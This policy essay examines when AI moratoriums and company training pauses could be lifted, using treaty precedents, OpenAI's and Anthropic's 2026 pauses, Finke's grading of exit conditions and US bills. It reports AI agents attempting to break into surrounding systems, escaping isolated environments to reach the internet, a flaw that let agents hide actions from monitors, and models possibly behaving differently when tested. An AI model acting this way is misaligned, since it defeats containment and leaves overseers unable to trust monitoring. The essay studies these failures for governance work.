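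Military projects may be the hardest obstacle. If a treaty exempted them, the most dangerous work could move there. A treaty that covered them would require generals to give up hacking tools and autonomous weapons that they expect their enemies to build. The understanding between Trump and Xi that humans must remain involved in major military decisions does not address this problem, because it concerns the use of AI and not its development. According to VOA, the understanding does not appear in any written statement from the talks, and Bessent said that competition would continue.

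Armies have accepted bans without a military exemption before. The Chemical Weapons Convention forbids every member to have chemical weapons, and the United States and Russia destroyed tens of thousands of tonnes of them. But by then most generals saw poison gas as a clumsy, hard-to-control weapon that they could do without. They are unlikely to see advanced AI that way unless they become convinced that they could not control it either.

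## When could a shutdown or a moratorium be lifted?

A state deciding whether to join a moratorium will want to know how it ends. A ban without an end condition may last forever or collapse when its members lose patience. A known end date lets members prepare to resume the banned work as soon as the ban expires. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited new battleships to 35,000 tons, and in December 1934 Japan gave the required two years' notice that it would leave. While the limits still applied, Japanese engineers designed the *Yamato*, a battleship nearly twice that size, and workers laid its keel in November 1937, ten months after the treaty expired.

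A stop can be abandoned before its end condition is met, even when that condition is clear. Anthropic had pledged to pause training of more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind, and to continue once they caught up. It dropped the pledge in February 2026. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, who saw little sense in "unilateral commitments" if "competitors are blazing ahead".

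### Restarting a single system

The June order against Anthropic set no condition for lifting it. According to Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, Commerce Secretary Lutnick withdrew it after Anthropic promised to look for and address security risks, cooperate with the government on protocols for current and future models, and report malicious activity. All three promises concern Anthropic's later conduct, and none required it to show that Fable 5 no longer had the weakness that prompted the order, although Anthropic had by then built a classifier to fix it.

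Lutnick could reimpose the order if Anthropic broke these promises. They are so vague that an official could nearly always conclude that the company had not looked hard enough for risks.

Alex Sobel's amendment to the British cyber security bill would require the operator to take mitigating measures and set up monitoring before a restart, which would tie the restart more closely to the danger. An inspector can easily check that a monitor exists, but not whether it would catch the next failure. Orders under the AI Kill Switch Act would have no expiry date.

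### What the companies waited for

In the summer and autumn of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic paused parts of their own work and then had to decide when to restart. Much of the paused work was reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for good results.

| Pause | What stopped | Stated condition for restarting | Who checked | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
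| OpenAI, announced 18 August | Reinforcement learning on models meant for release, for two weeks; the largest planned run, for longer | Safer research environments and, for the largest run, more evidence of alignment | OpenAI | The largest run restarted on 28 August |
| Anthropic, announced 31 August | Outside hacking tests, some internal tests, and high-risk training environments for several weeks | Stronger isolation and monitoring | Anthropic, with a METR review planned | Most work had resumed by 31 August |
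| OpenAI, September | Training, evaluation and tool use by its most capable models | A confirmed fix and further attack tests | OpenAI | Training resumed on 1 October |

OpenAI's reasons changed between stopping its largest run and restarting it. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) said the company wanted "more evidence of alignment before proceeding", meaning evidence that its models behave as intended. *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the run restarted once OpenAI had put new safety and security requirements in place. A company can complete security measures by working hard, but completing them does not make the model behave as intended.

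OpenAI did have some evidence about behaviour from tests that gave models the hardest tasks from July's hacking exercises and checked whether they tried to break into the surrounding systems. GPT-5.6 Sol tried in 56% of the tests and Astra in none. But the paused run was for future versions of Astra, which might behave differently.

A perfect score can also hide rare failures. If a model misbehaves in a fraction p of runs, the chance that n independent tests all come out clean is:

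(1 − p)^n

If a model misbehaves in 1 in 1,000 tests on average, it takes about 3,000 tests to bring the chance of seeing no failures below 5%. The same model would still have about a 70% chance of misbehaving at least once in an exercise with 1,200 agents, roughly the number that exchanged messages in July. A restart condition based on tests should therefore specify how rare failures must be and how many tests are needed to show it. Even then, the tests would not help if the model recognised them and changed its behaviour.

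On 20 September, 23 days after the large run restarted, an agent in training reached the internet through a gap in OpenAI's network filter. OpenAI's safety case had assumed the model could not do this, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models*. The agent got through even though the company had been tightening its network isolation for weeks, so new safeguards were poor evidence that the system was secure.

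OpenAI then set a more specific condition for resuming. It would first confirm that it had closed the gap and attack its own systems to look for others. It also decided never to resume training the model involved. In a looser statement, quoted in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026), OpenAI promised to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". Outsiders could hardly check that confidence, though they could check whether OpenAI had fixed the gap.

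OpenAI resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October, after an 11-day pause that began in September, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. That count seems to start on 20 September, when OpenAI stopped the affected run. It decided on the wider pause later, so most of the work probably stopped for less than 11 days. OpenAI explained the restart in *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October, three weeks after training resumed.

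OpenAI tested the new defences with its own AI agents. The agents escaped from their isolated environments and reached the live internet, and the company fixed the flaws they had used. It said it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. A difficult route could still exist, and a more capable model might find it.

In a separate pilot review, METR and Redwood Research found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified the fixes by 22 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

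Anthropic restarted its work in stages. *Anthropic остановила кибериспытания Claude после несанкционированных действий моделей* (2026) describes a new classifier that blocks an agent's attempts to access the internet without authorisation, ends the task and alerts a person. Some high-risk training environments stayed closed until staff had reviewed them by hand or updated the classifier. This is sensible because harmless work does not have to wait for the most dangerous work.

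Anthropic said in mid-August that its most capable models would not need a pause if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). That view is compatible with closing particular environments. But Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause* (2026) reports that Anthropic also delayed the initial training of a new frontier model for more than a month to protect its weights and other secrets from theft. In the filing, Anthropic warned investors that pauses could delay revenue and leave it behind its competitors.

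A company that decides for itself when to restart therefore loses money each day it delays for safety. In aviation, regulators make that decision instead of the manufacturer. The FAA grounded the Boeing 737 MAX for 20 months, although Boeing had hoped to return it to service within the first year. The FAA let the aircraft fly again only after Boeing had redesigned the flight-control software, and it required new pilot training. European and Chinese regulators made their own decisions later.

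### What would end a moratorium?

There is no agreed test for safe superintelligence, whereas aviation regulators know roughly what a safe aircraft looks like. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, looked for precedents in eight arrangements, including nuclear treaties, the Washington Naval Treaty and the Paris climate agreement. None specifies an achievement that would bring it to an end. They mostly set rules for states that want to leave before the treaty has achieved its purpose.

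Several of these treaties let a state withdraw if "extraordinary events" have jeopardised its supreme interests, and the state itself decides whether they have. The United States used such a clause in 2002 to leave the treaty limiting missile defences. Governments dealt with the ozone layer differently, agreeing in the Vienna Convention of 1985 to study the problem and setting binding limits two years later in the Montreal Protocol.

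According to Finke, an exit condition should be accurate, so that states meet it only when the risk has fallen, and states should be able to verify that they have met it. It should also leave them enough sovereignty to accept the agreement and, preferably, have worked in earlier treaties. Finke ranks accuracy first and precedent last. Accuracy is hard to achieve because companies will try to satisfy the condition regardless of its purpose, while opponents of AI may try to keep the ban after the danger has passed.

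Finke grades seven options. The last column combines the paper's criticisms with some that follow from them.

| Condition for relaxing the limit | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Medium | High | Low | The ban outlasts the danger |
| A fixed date | Low | High | Medium | Developers prepare for the day it ends |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Members dispute whether a withdrawal is legitimate |
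| No AI incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Someone stages an incident to prolong the ban |
| A global AI project | Medium | High | Low | A state blocks the exit by refusing to take part |
| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Governments disagree about how much is enough |
| Conditions that the parties agree later | Not graded | Not graded | High | They never agree |

A rule that the ban can be lifted only after a period with no AI incidents would probably keep it in place forever, since one database recorded 370 incidents in 2025. If such a period did occur, the rule could lead to the ban being lifted too early, because a lack of incidents under restrictions is weak evidence about what would happen without them.

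Preparedness, which covers safety research and society's ability to cope with AI, is the only condition for lifting the limit that Finke grades high for accuracy. The parties could ask a council of experts whether lifting the limit would make human extinction more likely, but governments might weigh the risks differently and resent being bound by the answer. The parties could instead name specific research problems for scientists to solve first, such as proving mathematically that an AI's outputs meet safety requirements. Finke acknowledges that many developers treat provably safe AI as unattainable.

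A practical safety test is easier to pass, but its results are also easier to misread. Finke describes one in which people spent about 3,000 hours trying to get past an AI's safeguards, and nobody succeeded on all ten test cases. When the developers opened a challenge to the public, several people beat every case within five days. A company could therefore run a test honestly and pass only because the test was too small.

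Finke recommends imposing a compute limit at once and settling the exit conditions later. A new organisation would have five years to propose conditions covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the parties had not agreed on conditions by then, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. A state could withdraw sooner if extraordinary events occurred, but it would have to give four months' notice, which is about the shortest time anyone has taken to build a frontier data centre. The notice period is meant to let members respond if a country outside the agreement starts catching up.

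The five-year deadline is the weak point, because extending the agreement also requires consent. A government that wanted to race could reject every proposed condition, refuse an extension and wait for the deadline. Finke suggests that a subset of the parties could approve the conditions, but the United States and China would probably not let others outvote them. Better algorithms would also weaken the limit before anyone had agreed that relaxing it was safe.

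### Exits in the treaty draft and the American bills

| End condition | Can anyone measure it? | Can someone fake it? | Who certifies it? | What if nobody meets it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finke's plan: the parties agree on conditions and meet them | Depends on the conditions | Yes, by building systems to pass the tests | The parties, advised by a new organisation | The agreement ends unless they extend it |
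| MIRI's draft: superintelligence is safe to develop | Only roughly | Yes, by exaggerating progress in safety research | Member states, presumably | The ban continues |
| Data-centre bill: Congress expressly ends the ban | Yes | Congress could pass a weak law and call it comprehensive | Congress | The ban continues |
| Sanders and Casar's pause: a new department has staff and rules | Mostly | Yes, by writing empty rules | The executive branch, presumably | The pause continues |

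Scher and colleagues, quoted by Finke, name three requirements for ending the MIRI treaty. Experts would need to agree that the methods for controlling superintelligence are effective, governments would need strong controls on misuse and on the spread of the technology, and a globally monitored project would have to proceed "with due caution". These are reasonable aims, but governments could argue for years about whether they had achieved any of them.

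A state that left the treaty early would gain little freedom. Article XV requires 12 months' notice, during which the state must hand over its large chip clusters and chipmaking machines or permanently disable them. Article XII, which permits the use of force, would still apply to the state afterwards, so it would in effect remain bound by the ban. These terms are consistent with the drafters' view of the danger, but they give a state that wants to build advanced AI a strong reason to keep its chips and break the treaty rather than withdraw.

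The data-centre bill is much easier to interpret. Its moratorium "shall not be lifted" until Congress passes a law that "expressly terminates" it, as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers*. A later Congress could repeal the whole bill anyway, so the clause's main effect is to keep the moratorium in place if Congress does nothing. AI companies, which can now keep building while Congress argues, would have to wait, and this would give them a strong reason to want safety legislation. The bill would also let a minority in the Senate prolong the ban by blocking the law needed to end it.

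Scripps News' *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (2026) reports that Sanders and Casar's pause on advanced AI would last until the new department was fully staffed and had written safety rules. MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) adds that the department would need a process for reviewing models. The pause would therefore end once the regulator was ready, and the regulator would then decide whether each model was safe enough to release.

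That is a sensible way to end a pause, but it depends on who runs the department. A president who disliked the pause could quickly appoint officials to write permissive rules, while one who wanted it to continue could leave posts empty. Staffing a regulator can also take longer than anyone intends. For most of 2020, a presidential election year, the Federal Election Commission had too few members to enforce election law.

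The bill sets no condition for lifting its ban on superintelligence. Companies that broke the ban might have to surrender their technology to the government for destruction, Scripps News reports. Once a system was destroyed, nobody could restart it, even if officials had misjudged it. The AI Kill Switch Act would instead require a company to preserve the weights of a model it had shut down.
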